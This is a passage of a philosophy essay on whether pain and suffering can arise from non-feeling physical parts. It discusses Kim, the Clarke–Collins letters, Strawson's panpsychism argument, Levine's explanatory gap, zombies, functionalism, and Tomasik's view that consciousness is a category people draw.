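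### Kim's three steps

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, gave a general account of explanations like this one. He called it functional reduction. His own example, which he admitted was simplified, is the gene. Biologists first understood a gene as whatever passes on characteristics from parents to offspring. After years of research they found that DNA does this, and they worked out how. In Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, the procedure has three steps:

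1. Define the property by its causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it brings about in turn.
2. Find what fills that role in the thing in question.
3. Explain, from a theory of the parts, how it does so.

To have a property E is just to have some more basic property P that is caused by certain conditions and causes certain effects.

For the chair, in the first step we might define E as having some structure that holds a sitting person up at about knee height and supports their back. In the second step we find that structure, which here is four wooden legs under a seat, with a backrest. In another chair it might be a bent steel tube or a moulded plastic shell. Kim allows for this, because a definition by role doesn't require the same material every time. In the third step we calculate the forces and explain why wood resists crushing and bending.

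The first step requires deciding what to include in the definition. A broken chair in a museum is still a chair in the ordinary sense, though it can't hold anyone up, so the definition captures only part of what people mean by the word. Kim accepts that the line between what belongs to a definition and what people merely know about a thing is vague. This doesn't support Cooper's suggestion that chairness is imaginary, because even if people decide what to call a chair, their decision doesn't affect whether a particular arrangement of wood will bear 785 newtons without tipping.

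Kim also rules out explaining a property with a law that already mentions it. After watching many chairs, someone could state a law that things with legs arranged in this way hold people up, and could then reliably predict that the next one will. Kim calls this an inductive prediction. It assumes the connection between the parts and the property, which a reduction has to explain. The calculation for the chair uses no such law.

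### Clarke and Collins on thinking matter

Three centuries ago, two English writers argued about whether such explanations could extend to the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003), an entry by William Uzgalis, traces their dispute to John Locke's remark that God might, for all anyone knows, have given suitably arranged matter the power of thought. In 1706 the biblical scholar Henry Dodwell argued that the soul would perish at death unless God intervened. Samuel Clarke, a clergyman and leading defender of Newton's physics, feared that this would encourage the belief that the soul is material, and set out to prove that it could not be. Anthony Collins, a free-thinker and friend of Locke, attacked the proof. Their public letters continued until 1708 and, according to Attfield, ran to more than 400 pages and six editions.

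Clarke argued that matter always consists of separate parts. If matter were conscious by nature, every particle would contain countless consciousnesses, and if it were not, no arrangement of it could be one conscious being. He asked his readers to imagine three particles, or three hundred, a mile apart, which he thought plainly don't make up a single conscious being. If we move them together until they touch, he said, they are still as distinct from one another as before, and he asked how putting them into any system could then make them one conscious being.

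Clarke's thought experiment proves less than he wanted. Four chair legs a mile apart can't hold anyone up, but they can when fixed under a seat, even though they are still four distinct pieces of wood. Parts can therefore remain distinct and still do something new together. Clarke needed a separate reason to think that consciousness is unlike a chair's power to hold someone up.

Collins replied with a rose. A rose can produce a sweet smell in us, though none of its particles can do so singly. He thought that consciousness might belong to a brain in the same way, as a power of the whole that none of the particles has. Clarke answered by sorting all properties into three classes:

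- Real qualities, which belong to the thing itself. Size and motion are examples in matter, and Clarke put consciousness here too.
- Effects that a thing produces in something else. Heat, taste and sound, as we experience them, belong to whoever perceives them.
- Mere names for the effects of moving matter. Clarke's first examples were magnetism, electrical attraction and gravity.

Clarke counted only the first class as real, and he held that a real quality of a material whole must be present in its parts in due proportion, as the height of a wall is present in its bricks. This comes close to saying that the real properties of matter are exactly those Wimsatt would call aggregates. Clarke exempted consciousness from the rule that a whole's quality must be the sum of its parts' qualities, but he still denied that a whole could be conscious if its parts were not. He thought consciousness was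 a single, undivided power, which could belong only to a single, undivided thing, a soul.

Clarke put the smell of the rose in the second class. Collins objected that he had meant the organisation of the rose that causes the smell, not the smell in somebody's mind. He also gave the example of an eye. However finely we divide a piece of matter, he wrote, its parts still have size, but if we alter the smallest part of an eye, the eye loses its power to contribute to seeing. This is an exaggeration, since an eye can still see after a small injury, but the contrast is sound. Clarke answered that the eye's power to see was a mere name, not a real quality.

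That reply makes Clarke's rule very hard to refute, but only because whenever Collins found a power of a whole that was not a sum, Clarke could move it into the third class. That class grew longer as the letters went on. It even included gravity, because Clarke thought matter was inert and God continually moved it. On his view, the 785 newtons would be God's doing and not a power of the sitter's body. If the third class takes in everything that depends on arrangement, the rule is true only because of how Clarke uses the word "real".

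In his *Reply* of 1707, which Barham and Keck excerpt in *Does Matter Think?*, Collins attacked Clarke's list of the kinds of power in matter. He called Clarke's reasoning an argument from ignorance, since Clarke had shown at most that he knew of no other kinds. Collins suggested that different particles might have different powers, and that when they unite, the resulting power might belong to no single part and resemble none of the parts' powers. He denied that such a power would come from nothing, because the particles' combined powers would cause it.

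Clarke's worry about getting something from nothing came from a wider view that an effect can only inherit what was already in its cause, as a family can only hand down what it owns. Uzgalis (2025), in *Notes to Anthony Collins*, borrows the name "heirloom theory" for this view. Cooper's complaint about feelings that appear from nowhere relies on a similar idea. The chair and the oscillator count against the heirloom theory if it requires the cause to have the same property beforehand, but they are compatible with it if it only requires the causes to fully account for the effect.

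### Powers of the same kind

Clarke's rule was that the powers of a whole are sums of powers *of the same kind* in its parts. Later in the exchange, Collins tried to show that this rule was ambiguous by distinguishing numerical powers from generical ones. A numerical power is a specific way of being shaped or moving, such as being round. A generical power is the broad kind to which it belongs, such as having a shape. A round body doesn't consist of round parts, so the rule is false for numerical powers. Its parts do have shapes, though, and Collins accepted the rule for generical powers. He concluded that if consciousness is a specific form of motion, it can result from other forms of motion in particles that are not conscious.

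As Attfield reports, Clarke had a good reply. He said that the arcs of a circle already fit the same formula as the circle, so roundness doesn't come from anything of a different sort. Likewise, the harmony of a musical instrument is only motion in the instrument and sound in the mind. The question was whether consciousness is a form of motion, and Clarke thought the idea absurd. To counter Collins, he quoted the materialist Thomas Hobbes, who held that motion can produce only motion.

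Modern readers disagree about who won this debate. Rozemond (2009), in *Can Matter Think?*, stresses that Clarke's rule depended on his view of causation. According to Uzgalis's account of her article, she thinks Collins lost because he accepted the rule for generical powers. In her view, this meant giving up the claim that a whole can have really new properties, and he fell back on the view that consciousness is a form of motion, which she finds unattractive. She suggests that he could have avoided this by rejecting Clarke's idea of what a cause must be like, as Hume later did, but that he didn't.

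In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Uzgalis replies that Collins conceded nothing, because he introduced the distinction to expose Clarke's mistake. Powers as they actually exist are numerical, so they can still be new. Collins also rejected the idea that causes must resemble their effects, anticipating Hume. On thought, he followed Locke, who had said that unthinking matter could never have produced an eternal mind, but that an all-powerful God could make matter think. Locke believed that God had already done something similar by connecting motions in the brain with experiences of colour and sound, which are nothing like those motions. Clarke insisted that not even God could make matter think, and Uzgalis calls the result a stand-off.

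Uzgalis seems right that Collins did not mean to concede, but this defence leaves Collins with a problem. The rose and the eye are persuasive because their powers follow from the arrangement of their parts, with no further act of God. If God has to step in to make organised matter think, thought doesn't follow from the organisation as sight was supposed to, and the examples no longer support Collins's case about thought. Otherwise, Collins still has to explain how motion amounts to consciousness, which he never did.

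Collins was right about the narrower claim that wholes can have real powers that none of their parts have. Uzgalis notes that Collins defended it some 137 years before John Stuart Mill, with whom historians usually begin the history of emergence. Clarke was also right that the example of an eye doesn't settle the case of consciousness. A reader may accept that the eye's power is only a name for certain motions and still find it hard to believe the same of a toothache.

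Nor does it help Clarke to appeal to broad kinds. As Attfield points out, whether two qualities are of the same kind depends on how broadly we draw the kinds. A wheel has something its parts lack if the kind is roundness, but not if the kind is shape. With a kind as broad as "physical property", any power of a brain that turned out to be physical would count as the same kind as its parts' properties. We often find out that two things are of the same kind only after someone has explained one by the other. Heat, apart from how it feels, once seemed quite different from motion. Physicists now explain the temperature of a gas by the average energy of its moving molecules, so the two no longer seem to be of different kinds.

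### What survives of claim (5)

Claim (5) is false as a general rule about properties. A whole can have a property, and even a kind of property, that none of its smallest parts has. The chair and the oscillator show this, and neither involves anything a critic could call magic. Claim (5) could still be true of feeling, but not because of any general rule about wholes.

The examples don't rule out a weaker principle, that whatever a whole has must be derivable from its parts, their arrangement and the laws that govern the parts. Attfield reaches something similar by revising Clarke's rule. He observes that even the height of a wall doesn't follow from the sizes of its bricks alone, because one also has to know how the bricks lie. Each derivation needs a statement of how the parts are related.

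Attfield then doubts that even the repaired rule covers clocks and horses. He argues that something could, without contradiction, have all the parts of a clock, correctly arranged, and yet be unable to tell the time. This is true if the only premises are the parts and their arrangement. But if the laws of mechanics are added, it follows that a wound spring connected to properly meshed wheels will turn the hands, unless something gets in the way. His more serious example is that a manufactured clock was *designed* to tell the time, which nobody could derive from its wheels and springs because it concerns the person who made it. So the principle should be limited to properties a whole has in itself, and where a property depends partly on the surroundings or the past, the premises must include those as well. A toothache is presumably a property the sufferer has in themselves at the time, though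 its causes may be earlier.

The British philosopher C. D. Broad stated the principle more carefully in 1925, in a passage that Kim quotes. On what Broad called the mechanistic view, someone who knew enough could in theory deduce how a whole behaves from how its components behave alone or in simpler wholes. Because evidence from simpler wholes is allowed, a carpenter can learn how wood bends by loading a single plank and apply the result to a chair, but may not add a special law that holds only for chairs. On the rival view, which Broad called the theory of emergence, the parts and their arrangement fix how the whole behaves, but nobody could deduce that behaviour from them. Whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right way, the result has the properties of silver chloride, but Broad thought that no amount of knowledge about silver and chlorine separately would have let a chemist predict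 those properties.

He was wrong about chemistry, as Kim says the emergentists generally were, though the mistake was understandable before solid-state physics and molecular biology. A missing derivation may therefore show only that a science is young. But nobody has proved that the weaker principle holds everywhere, even for lifeless things. *Functional reduction and emergence in the physical sciences* (2006) argues that Kim's model breaks down for some physical properties at different spatial scales. If that is correct, some properties of wholes need a different sort of explanation from the one that works for chairs. The principle is best taken as a very successful generalisation that a person could reject without contradiction.

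The principle's consequence for suffering is weaker than (5). It requires only that someone could, in principle, work out that the whole is in pain from facts about its particles, their arrangement and their laws, even if no particle feels anything. Cooper could still argue for (5) from it, but he would need the further premise that no such facts could ever be enough. The examples of chairs and eyes can't refute that premise, because there we only have to derive what an object can do, and it is not obvious that being in pain is only a matter of what a body can do.

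## Whether feeling can be derived from non-feeling parts

Cooper gave no argument that facts about unfeeling particles could never be enough for pain, but Strawson (2006), in *Realistic Monism*, had offered one twelve years earlier. Strawson was writing for philosophers who believe that everything in the concrete world is physical, and also that people really have experiences. His word "experience" covers feelings of every kind. The argument has five premises:

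- (P1) Experience is real and, like everything else in the concrete world, physical.
- (P2) Everything physical consists of basic constituents, such as particles, fields or strings.
- (P3) Whatever emerges from those constituents depends wholly on them.
- (P4) Such dependence can't be brute. Something about the constituents must account for what emerges.
- (P5) Nothing about constituents that are wholly without experience could account for experience.

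If all five are true, at least some of the basic constituents have experience. This contradicts (4) and brings Strawson close to panpsychism.

He treats (P1) and (P2) as common ground. In a reply to his critics, *Panpsychism?* (2006), he stressed that the argument shows only what someone who already accepts physicalism must also accept. In *Mind under matter*, Coleman uses "smallism" for the view that the properties and arrangement of the smallest things fix everything else. Coleman favours panpsychism but has doubts about smallism. A reader who rejects smallism can reject the argument at the start.

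### Strawson on brute emergence

Strawson takes (P3) to be true by definition, because any aspect of an experience that came from elsewhere would not have emerged from the particles. For (P4), he argues that if emergence were brute, with no reason at all why a certain arrangement of matter should feel like anything, each new experience would be a miracle. But these miracles would occur according to a law, which he regards as a contradiction. He adds that if emergence could be brute, anything might come from anything, and dross might turn into gold.

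This conclusion is hasty. A basic law connecting one sort of brain activity with one sort of pain would be specific, so it would give no reason to expect unrelated transformations, such as dross turning into gold. But feeling would then be strongly emergent, and the question here is whether it could be derived from parts that don't feel, as a chair's strength can be derived from its parts. For that question, we can grant (P4) and examine (P5).

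Strawson accepts liquidity as a case of emergence. No single water molecule is liquid, but at ordinary temperatures the molecules slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice, and a liquid just is a great many molecules behaving that way. Strawson also mentions the hexagonal cells that form in a thin layer of oil heated evenly from below. In both cases, the concepts of shape, size, mass, charge, number, position and motion are enough to describe both the parts and the whole, so the explanation from one to the other has no gap. How water looks and feels is a separate matter, because that belongs to the experience of the person looking at it or touching it.

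Strawson says that eleven things that are not cricket teams can easily make up a cricket team. The players must know the rules, so a team depends on minds as well as on positions and motions, but Strawson can allow this because he counts the players' experiences among the physical facts. He thinks experience itself is different because no description of particles in terms of mass, charge and motion, however long, includes how anything feels.

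Strawson compares getting experience from things without experience to getting size from things without size. Suppose that the basic constituents of matter are mathematical points with no size, and that they make up things with size when they stand in certain relations. Strawson expects readers to find this absurd, and he thinks both cases are impossible in the same way. Leibniz made a similar comparison in a letter of 1702, where he wrote that a surface never becomes a solid body, however often one folds it.

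The comparison is less helpful to Strawson than he hopes. In standard geometry, a line one metre long consists entirely of points that have no length. Even two point particles a metre apart form a pair that is a metre across, because of the distance between them. Strawson replies that concrete objects differ from geometrical ones, since nothing real can fit at a point. He then considers a harder case, in which things in space arise from things that are not in space. He admits that he knows almost nothing about this case and relies on what he calls an argument from the gut. He also says that if this turned out to be possible, it would show only that he had picked the wrong comparison, which means the comparison can't be much of a test of (P5).

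Things without mass can make up something that has mass, although Coleman, restating Strawson's challenge, uses mass as an example and asks how they ever could. A particle of light has no mass, but physicists calculate the mass of a system from its total energy E and total momentum p by the formula m = √(E² − p²c²)/c², where c is the speed of light. Two particles of light with the same energy e, moving in opposite directions, have a total energy of 2e and a total momentum of zero, so the pair has a mass of 2e/c². The derivation works because each particle has energy and momentum, and mass depends on those. This case therefore resembles liquidity, and it doesn't show how to make feelings. But it is a reason not to rely on a strong sense that some property must be present in the most basic parts.

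Particles might have "proto-experiential" features, which are not themselves experience but are just what experience needs. Strawson argues that this only renames the problem. If such a feature is wholly non-experiential, we still don't know how it could yield a feeling, and if it is a faint or strange kind of experience, his opponents have accepted his conclusion. He admits that he has no argument for the first half of this reply, only an intuition.

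In *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*, a review of seventeen published replies to Strawson, Stubenberg reports an objection by the philosopher Daniel Stoljar. Strawson insists that physics describes only the structure of matter, so nobody knows what matter is like in itself. Yet he is sure that matter without experience could never produce experience (P5). Stoljar thinks Strawson can't consistently hold both views. Strawson could answer that we sometimes know what a thing can't do without knowing much about it. For example, if I know only that a number is odd, I can still know that it isn't divisible by two. But a proof connects those two properties, and Strawson has no such proof about matter and feeling, so his ignorance of matter should make him less sure of (P5).

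### Leibniz's mill and the explanatory gap

The same intuition is behind a much older thought experiment. In *Monadology*, begun in 1714, the German philosopher Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something simple, not to a machine.

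Scholars disagree about how Leibniz reached this conclusion. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds two arguments in his writings. In the letter of 1702, Leibniz defines perception as the representation of many things in one simple thing. A brain has parts, so by that definition it can't perceive. Duncan points out that a materialist has no reason to accept the definition. In the *New Essays*, Leibniz relies instead on the premise that whatever happens naturally must be explicable. He says that nobody can conceive of sizes, shapes and motions combining to produce thought, so matter doesn't think unless God intervenes. Duncan reads the passage about the visitor in the *Monadology* as this second argument. On that reading, its main premise is close to Strawson's (P4).

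Leibniz's imagined walk through a perceiving machine the size of a mill proves little unless the visitor understands every part and how the parts work together, and still can't explain perception. Someone who knew nothing about milling could walk through an ordinary mill without finding anything that explained flour. Leibniz was confident that even a visitor who understood the whole machine would fail to explain perception. He held that a fine machine differs from a mill only in degree, so sharper eyes would make no difference. But nobody has ever understood a brain as fully as the visitor would have to understand the machine.

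In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) named the problem the "explanatory gap". He compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. (C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre, used in these debates as a placeholder for whatever neuroscience eventually finds.) People knew heat by its effects, such as making mercury expand and some gases rise, before they knew what it was. Chemistry and physics explain how moving molecules produce these effects, which leaves nothing more to explain about heat.

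C-fibres explain much about pain in the same way. A sharp piece of metal excites nerve endings in the skin, which excite the C-fibres, which set off movements that take the body out of danger. But Levine says that pain also feels a certain way, and that nothing about the firing of C-fibres explains why it feels that way rather than another, or why it feels like anything at all.

Levine's argument depends on the premise that our concept of pain includes more than a causal role. He concludes that there is a gap in what we can explain, not that pain is something over and above the brain, and he says explicitly that the gap doesn't refute materialism.

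Levine also considers whether the link between C-fibres and pain might be a basic fact that needs no explanation, like the strength of gravity, which physicists accept without deriving it from anything deeper. He finds this odd because pain occurs only in highly organised things. If materialism is true, he thinks, unexplained facts belong at the most basic level of nature, not at the level of nervous systems. Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* reports that in later work Levine has come to doubt that physicalism can explain the link, and has moved towards strong emergence.

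### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no feelings. It cries out when it burns its hand, but it feels no pain. The argument concerns whether zombies could have existed, though hardly anyone believes they do. *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers 2002) states the argument formally. Let P be the whole truth about the physical world at the smallest scale, and let Q be some truth about feeling, for instance that someone has a toothache.

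- We can conceive of P being true and Q false.
- If we can conceive of this, it is possible.
- If it is possible, materialism is false.

The first step, that zombies are conceivable, already decides whether feeling can be derived from the physical facts. The second step takes the argument from what people can think to what the world is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, a common definition counts something as conceivable if and only if reasoning alone can't rule it out. If someone could work out from the physical facts that a person has toothache, reasoning alone would rule out a zombie with the same brain. Saying that zombies are conceivable in this sense is therefore the same as saying that nobody could derive feeling from the physical facts, so it can't also be evidence for that claim.

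People's apparent ability to imagine zombies without contradiction is rather weak evidence. Someone who has never studied mathematics can apparently imagine that pi is a fraction of whole numbers, though a proof shows that it isn't. Likewise, someone who knew no mechanics might think they could imagine an exact duplicate of a sound chair, under the same physical laws, collapsing under an ordinary sitter. Calculating the forces would show that they hadn't imagined it in enough detail. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that people who claim to imagine a zombie likewise always underestimate the task and leave out something their own definition requires.

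Chalmers replies that we can say which calculation the person overlooked about the chair, but nobody can say even what kind of calculation would be missing for pain. His general argument also explains why Strawson's single family of concepts seems not to extend to feeling. Its first premise is that physical accounts explain only structure and function, meaning how things are arranged in space and time and what they do. The second is that explaining structure and function isn't enough to explain feeling. It follows that no physical account explains feeling. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is very close to Levine's. Stoljar would also question the first, because there may be undiscovered kinds of physical facts, and zombies may seem conceivable only because we leave those facts out.

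The step from conceivable to possible can also be questioned. Some philosophers describe "anti-zombies", exact duplicates of us whose physical nature alone makes them conscious, and these seem conceivable too. But if anti-zombies are possible, zombies are not, because the same physical facts can't be both enough and not enough for feeling. So either one of the two is not conceivable, or some conceivable things are impossible. Chalmers denies that anti-zombies are conceivable.

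Strawson insists that feeling can't come from unfeeling matter, but he doesn't believe zombies are possible. He finds it wildly implausible that an atom-for-atom copy of a person would feel nothing, because he thinks the copy's atoms would have the same inner nature as the original's, including whatever experience that involves.

### Pain as a causal role

Functionalists deny that anything is left over. They hold that a mental state is whatever has certain causal relations to what happens to a creature, to its other internal states and to its behavior. If they are right, we can explain pain by Kim's procedure, just as we explained the chair.

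The first step might be to define pain as a state that damage to the body usually causes, and that seizes attention, makes the creature guard the injury, teaches it to avoid the cause, and produces a strong desire for the state to stop. The second is to find what fits this definition in humans, perhaps the firing of C-fibres together with certain brain activity. The third is to explain from the behaviour of cells, and finally of particles, how that activity has these causes and effects, without using any special law about pain. Neuroscience has not finished the second and third steps, but nobody in this dispute has shown why it couldn't.

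A functionalist and Levine can therefore agree about every nerve cell in the body, but they disagree about whether the definition in the first step was complete. If it was, the three steps derive pain from parts that feel nothing, and (5) is false of pain, as it is of chairs. If the definition left out how pain feels, the three steps explain only what pain does.

Functionalists can respond to the worry that their definition leaves something out by including much more than winces and cries. A bad toothache is awful because it is impossible to ignore, spoils food and company, makes an hour seem endless, and leaves the sufferer willing to give almost anything to be rid of it. These are all effects on the rest of the person's mental life, so they can go into the definition. Dennett describes consciousness as a huge collection of different informational capacities, not as a single separate thing.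 On that view, critics think something is left over because they have never tried to write out the whole list.

*Pain, qualia, and the explanatory gap* (1998) draws on the history, psychology and neurophysiology of pain to question whether there is any such thing as *the* quality of pain, which science supposedly leaves unexplained. Polger and Sufka argue that science has already explained some conscious experiences, and that believers in the gap are unpersuaded because they decided in advance that no data could close it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the gap as settled. Still, even if pain turns out to be several qualities, Levine could ask his question about each one.

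Functionalists also try to explain why people are so sure that something is missing. A brain that monitors its own states might produce the belief that pain has an indescribable extra quality, whether or not it has one. They argue that once we know what causes this belief, we have no reason to accept it, a position close to illusionism. Chalmers replies that even if such an explanation removes the evidence we get from other people's reports, each of us still has the evidence of being in pain.

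The philosopher Ned Block, whom Levine discusses, makes the boldest case against functionalism. He imagines the population of China organising itself so that its members' messages to one another match the functional description of a person in pain, and asks whether the nation would then be in pain, in addition to any pain its citizens feel. Block thinks it might well not be, but functionalists can accept that it would. The example makes their view harder to believe but hardly refutes it, since people have little experience of judging such cases and the story leaves out nearly all the detail.

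Neither side has a proof. Chalmers puts the burden of proof on functionalists, because most people, including most materialist philosophers, think that there is something to explain besides the functions. He says that arguments for functionalism often assume what they set out to show. For example, a functionalist may say that feelings aren't needed to explain behaviour, when the dispute is about whether behaviour is all that needs explaining. Strawson goes further, saying that to describe experience wholly in functional terms is to deny that it exists. When functionalists ask him what they have left out, he replies with a line attributed to Louis Armstrong, that anyone who has to ask will never know, and he accepts that the argument ends there.

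### Pain as a brain state

Other materialists agree with Levine that there is a gap, and that someone who had never felt pain could not work out from physical facts what it is like. They deny that this matters for what pain is. On their view, pain is a certain state of the brain, as water is H₂O, and we have two ways of thinking about it. A neuroscientist thinks of it in terms of cells and currents, while someone in pain thinks of it by recognising how it feels. Brian Loar, who developed this reply, argued that two very different concepts need not stand for two different properties.

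Some of these philosophers add that an identity doesn't need an explanation. Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, so it would be strange to ask why Twain was in the room whenever Clemens was. Papineau (2011) argues that there seems to be a gap only because we have a stubborn intuition that mind and brain are two things. If we really believed that pain was the brain state, we would stop asking why the brain state gives rise to it.

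Chalmers objects that ordinary identities can be worked out from other facts. Somebody who had followed Clemens from birth would know that he and Twain were one man, without needing a separate principle to connect them. Somebody who knew every physical fact about the world could work out that water is H₂O, because they could see that H₂O fills the lakes and quenches thirst. By contrast, the identity of pain with a brain state would have to be a basic principle that follows from nothing else. In the rest of science, he says, we call such principles laws of nature, and laws connect different things. Block and Robert Stalnaker have replied that even the facts about water don't follow by reasoning alone from the facts about particles, and the dispute continues.

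Levine takes another difference from the philosopher Saul Kripke. When people think they are imagining heat without moving molecules, they are really imagining something else that produces the same sensation of warmth. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because imagining something that feels exactly like pain is imagining pain. Identity theorists therefore need their account of the two concepts to explain why pain's identity with a physical state seems as if it could be false.

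Some physicalists try to explain why we find pain so puzzling by pointing to a feature of our concepts. Chalmers poses a dilemma for them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. If we can conceive of a physical duplicate of us without the feature, then physics can't explain the feature. If we can't, then zombies, which are physical duplicates of us that feel nothing, have the feature too, and Chalmers argues that it therefore can't explain how our knowledge of our own feelings differs from anything a zombie has. An identity theorist might accept that zombies would have the feature but deny that there is any such difference to explain, on the ground that zombies are impossible anyway. This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who already doubted the identity theory.

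The identity reply doesn't fit neatly into either of the two usual ways of rejecting (5). It holds that parts that feel nothing can make up a pain, but it doesn't claim that anyone could derive how the pain feels, and it adds no new law of nature. It can also satisfy (P4) in a sense. If someone asks what it is about the brain state that accounts for the pain, the answer is that the brain state is the pain. Strawson also accepts that experience is just neurons firing, but he differs from most identity theorists in thinking that physics and neuroscience leave out part of a neuron's nature.

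Even if we accept the identity, we still have to work out which brain state pain is, and Levine points out that this is difficult in practice. Aliens might behave exactly as we do when injured but have a hydraulic nervous system, with valves where we have C-fibres. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, the aliens feel none, but if it is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of those valves, they may be in agony. Every observation of human beings fits both hypotheses equally well. Levine adds that functionalists face a version of the same problem, because they have to decide how similar another creature's organisation must be to ours for it to feel pain. A derivation of how pain feels would settle such cases, but without one it is unclear what evidence could.

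### Angry atoms and the vitalists

Nobody can see how feeling could come from parts that don't feel, and an essay linked in two comments under Cooper's *Sentience* bears on how much we should infer from that. *Angry Atoms*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, asks readers to imagine being a hunter-gatherer who hears that people consist of something like tiny billiard balls. Billiard balls push things, but an angry man insults his enemy, plots against him and hides scorpions in his tent, and the hunter-gatherer can't see how the balls could know how to do that unless they were angry themselves.

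Yudkowsky says the missing idea was computation. A chess program lists the moves it could make, then the opponent's possible replies, then its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end, for example by counting the remaining pieces. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself, and makes the move that leads to the best result. None of the computer's transistors needs a little chess piece carved on it. Once we understand how a mechanism can plan, we can begin to see how a mechanism made of billiard balls could plan revenge, and even how wine could make it more likely to. He warns that merely saying neurons process information wouldn't be enough, because that gives a new name instead of an explanation.

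Descartes made the mistake this story illustrates. He thought no machine could use language creatively or respond sensibly to every sort of situation, so he concluded that human behaviour required an immaterial mind. Computers now hold conversations on almost any subject, so he was wrong at least about language.

But Yudkowsky limits his example to angry *behaviour*. He tells readers to forget about subjective experience for the moment, and calls the problem he has solved a practice problem. His essay is therefore a good answer to someone who says that atoms can't plot unless they are angry, but it doesn't explain how it feels to be angry. He concludes that science can cross such gaps if we don't trust the view from inside our own minds. His example doesn't support so ambitious a conclusion, because with pain the view from inside is part of what we want to explain.

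Vitalists believed that living things needed something beyond physics and chemistry, because they couldn't see how matter alone could grow, heal and reproduce. Biologists have since explained a great deal of this in chemical terms, and hardly anyone now thinks a vital force is needed. Many materialists expect that feeling will likewise be explained in terms of parts that don't feel.

Chalmers answers that the vitalists were puzzled about what living things *do*. They doubted that a mechanism could do these things, and the doubt went away when biologists found the mechanisms. C. D. Broad, for example, was a vitalist who thought that no mechanical account would explain the behaviour of living things. But he also thought that being alive just means behaving in certain ways, whereas being conscious does not. A person with both views can give up vitalism once biologists find the mechanisms, without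 changing their mind about feeling.

Strawson makes the same distinction with a machine that copies a child atom by atom. We can use physics, chemistry and biology to explain in great detail how the copy breathes, digests and grows, but we can't use them to explain its experience at all. He adds that many people in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries saw animal bodies as machines and were not much troubled by the problem of life, but found the problem of experience as hard as we do.

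The difference weakens the analogy considerably. Biology has succeeded at explaining structure and function, so its successes are good evidence that science will explain what pain does. They are much weaker evidence that science will explain how pain feels, unless that is also a matter of function, which is what functionalists and their opponents disagree about.

The vitalists' mistake still counts against Strawson. They were sure that something was impossible when they just didn't know how it happened, and (P5) rests on a very similar certainty. Nobody knows what a complete science of the brain would contain, and Strawson himself says that we know very little about what matter is. The lack of any derivation, or even an outline of one, is a fair reason to doubt that feeling is a compound property like being a chair, but not a good reason to be certain that particles feel.

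## Whether suffering is a category people draw

Anyone who tries to derive suffering from the behaviour of particles assumes that there is something definite to derive. That assumption is only partly true of chairs. We can work out from mechanics how much weight an object can bear and when it will tip over, but whether a tree stump beside a campfire is a chair depends on whether people sit on it and how they use the word. If suffering works the same way, someone who knew everything going on in a brain might have nothing left to find out, and the question of whether the brain "really" suffers would be about where to draw the boundary of a category.

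Most people think that suffering, unlike being a chair, doesn't depend on human purposes or categories. Animals were presumably in pain long before anyone had a word for pain, whereas nothing was a chair before there were people who wanted to sit down. A baby with earache suffers even if no one, including the baby, classifies its state as suffering. The pain depends on the baby's mind, but it doesn't seem to depend on anyone's purposes or way of speaking. Even the Abhidharma philosophers, who regarded persons as convenient labels, did not regard a moment of pain that way.

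### Tomasik's rock

Brian Tomasik thinks that asking whether a digital mind is really conscious is a question about how to use a word. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, he compares it to asking whether a large rock that holds the food at a beach picnic is a table. The rock has some features of a table and lacks others, so a dispute about whether it is one would only be about the word "table".

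Tomasik thinks that the particles in a computer or an insect simply move, and that which movements count as suffering depends on a definition. He compares "consciousness" with "justice", a word that people use for many different things. Once someone has chosen a definition, it is a matter of fact whether an insect's brain meets it. For example, if we decided that a creature suffers only if it keeps track of its own pain signals, biologists could investigate whether insects do that. Tomasik himself defines a conscious emotion as a physical operation that he cares about morally. He admits that this is arbitrary, but he thinks all caring is arbitrary in the same way, because even if physicists discovered a "pain particle", we would still have to decide to care about it.

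Adriano Mannino objected in an online discussion with Tomasik that nobody learns what pain is from a definition. He said that he knew what pain was because he sometimes had it, and that by "pain" he meant *this*. Tomasik answers that pointing works for electrons because they are all exactly alike, so one example fixes what the word covers. But minds differ. If "pain" meant exactly the state Mannino was in, nobody else would ever be in pain, and if it means any state similar enough to his, someone has to say which similarities count.

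This is a good point about other creatures, but it doesn't make Mannino's own pain a matter of classification. Pointing at a dining table and saying "this" may not settle whether the rock is a table, but the dining table still exists. Tomasik doesn't deny this. He says that his own experiences are vivid and that pain hurts no less once we know how nerves produce it. So his comparison is about marginal cases, such as insects and computers.

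Even for those cases, the comparison clearly illustrates Tomasik's view of the mind but persuades only people who already hold it. The two sides in the dispute over the rock agree on its shape, its height and what people do with it. Someone who wonders whether there is anything it is like to be an insect thinks a fact is still missing after biologists have described its whole nervous system. Tomasik says there is no such further fact, because he takes feelings to be certain kinds of computation.

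Mannino also objected that if "pain" were only a label for some behaviour, a person who swapped the labels "pain" and "pleasure" would just be talking differently. Tomasik replied that the labels carry moral attitudes, so people who disagree about them are disagreeing about how to respond. Without the ethics, he said, the dispute would be trivial. This is hard to believe, because a hermit with a toothache is in pain even if nobody has any attitude to him. Tomasik could say that the hermit's own brain wants the state to stop, but then a fact about the hermit determines whether he is in pain, rather than our decision to care about him.

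The question of how widely to draw the category came up again in comments under Rob Bensinger's *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* (2021). Bensinger thinks human consciousness is a huge and peculiar mechanism, and that simpler versions of it in animals might lack large parts and do something quite different. Tomasik compared this with caring a great deal about piston steam engines and hardly at all about other engines. He thought an animal that reflects on its own states in a simpler way might still matter to some degree. If consciousness is a category like "engine", the two could know all the facts about animals and still disagree.

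### Johnson's objections

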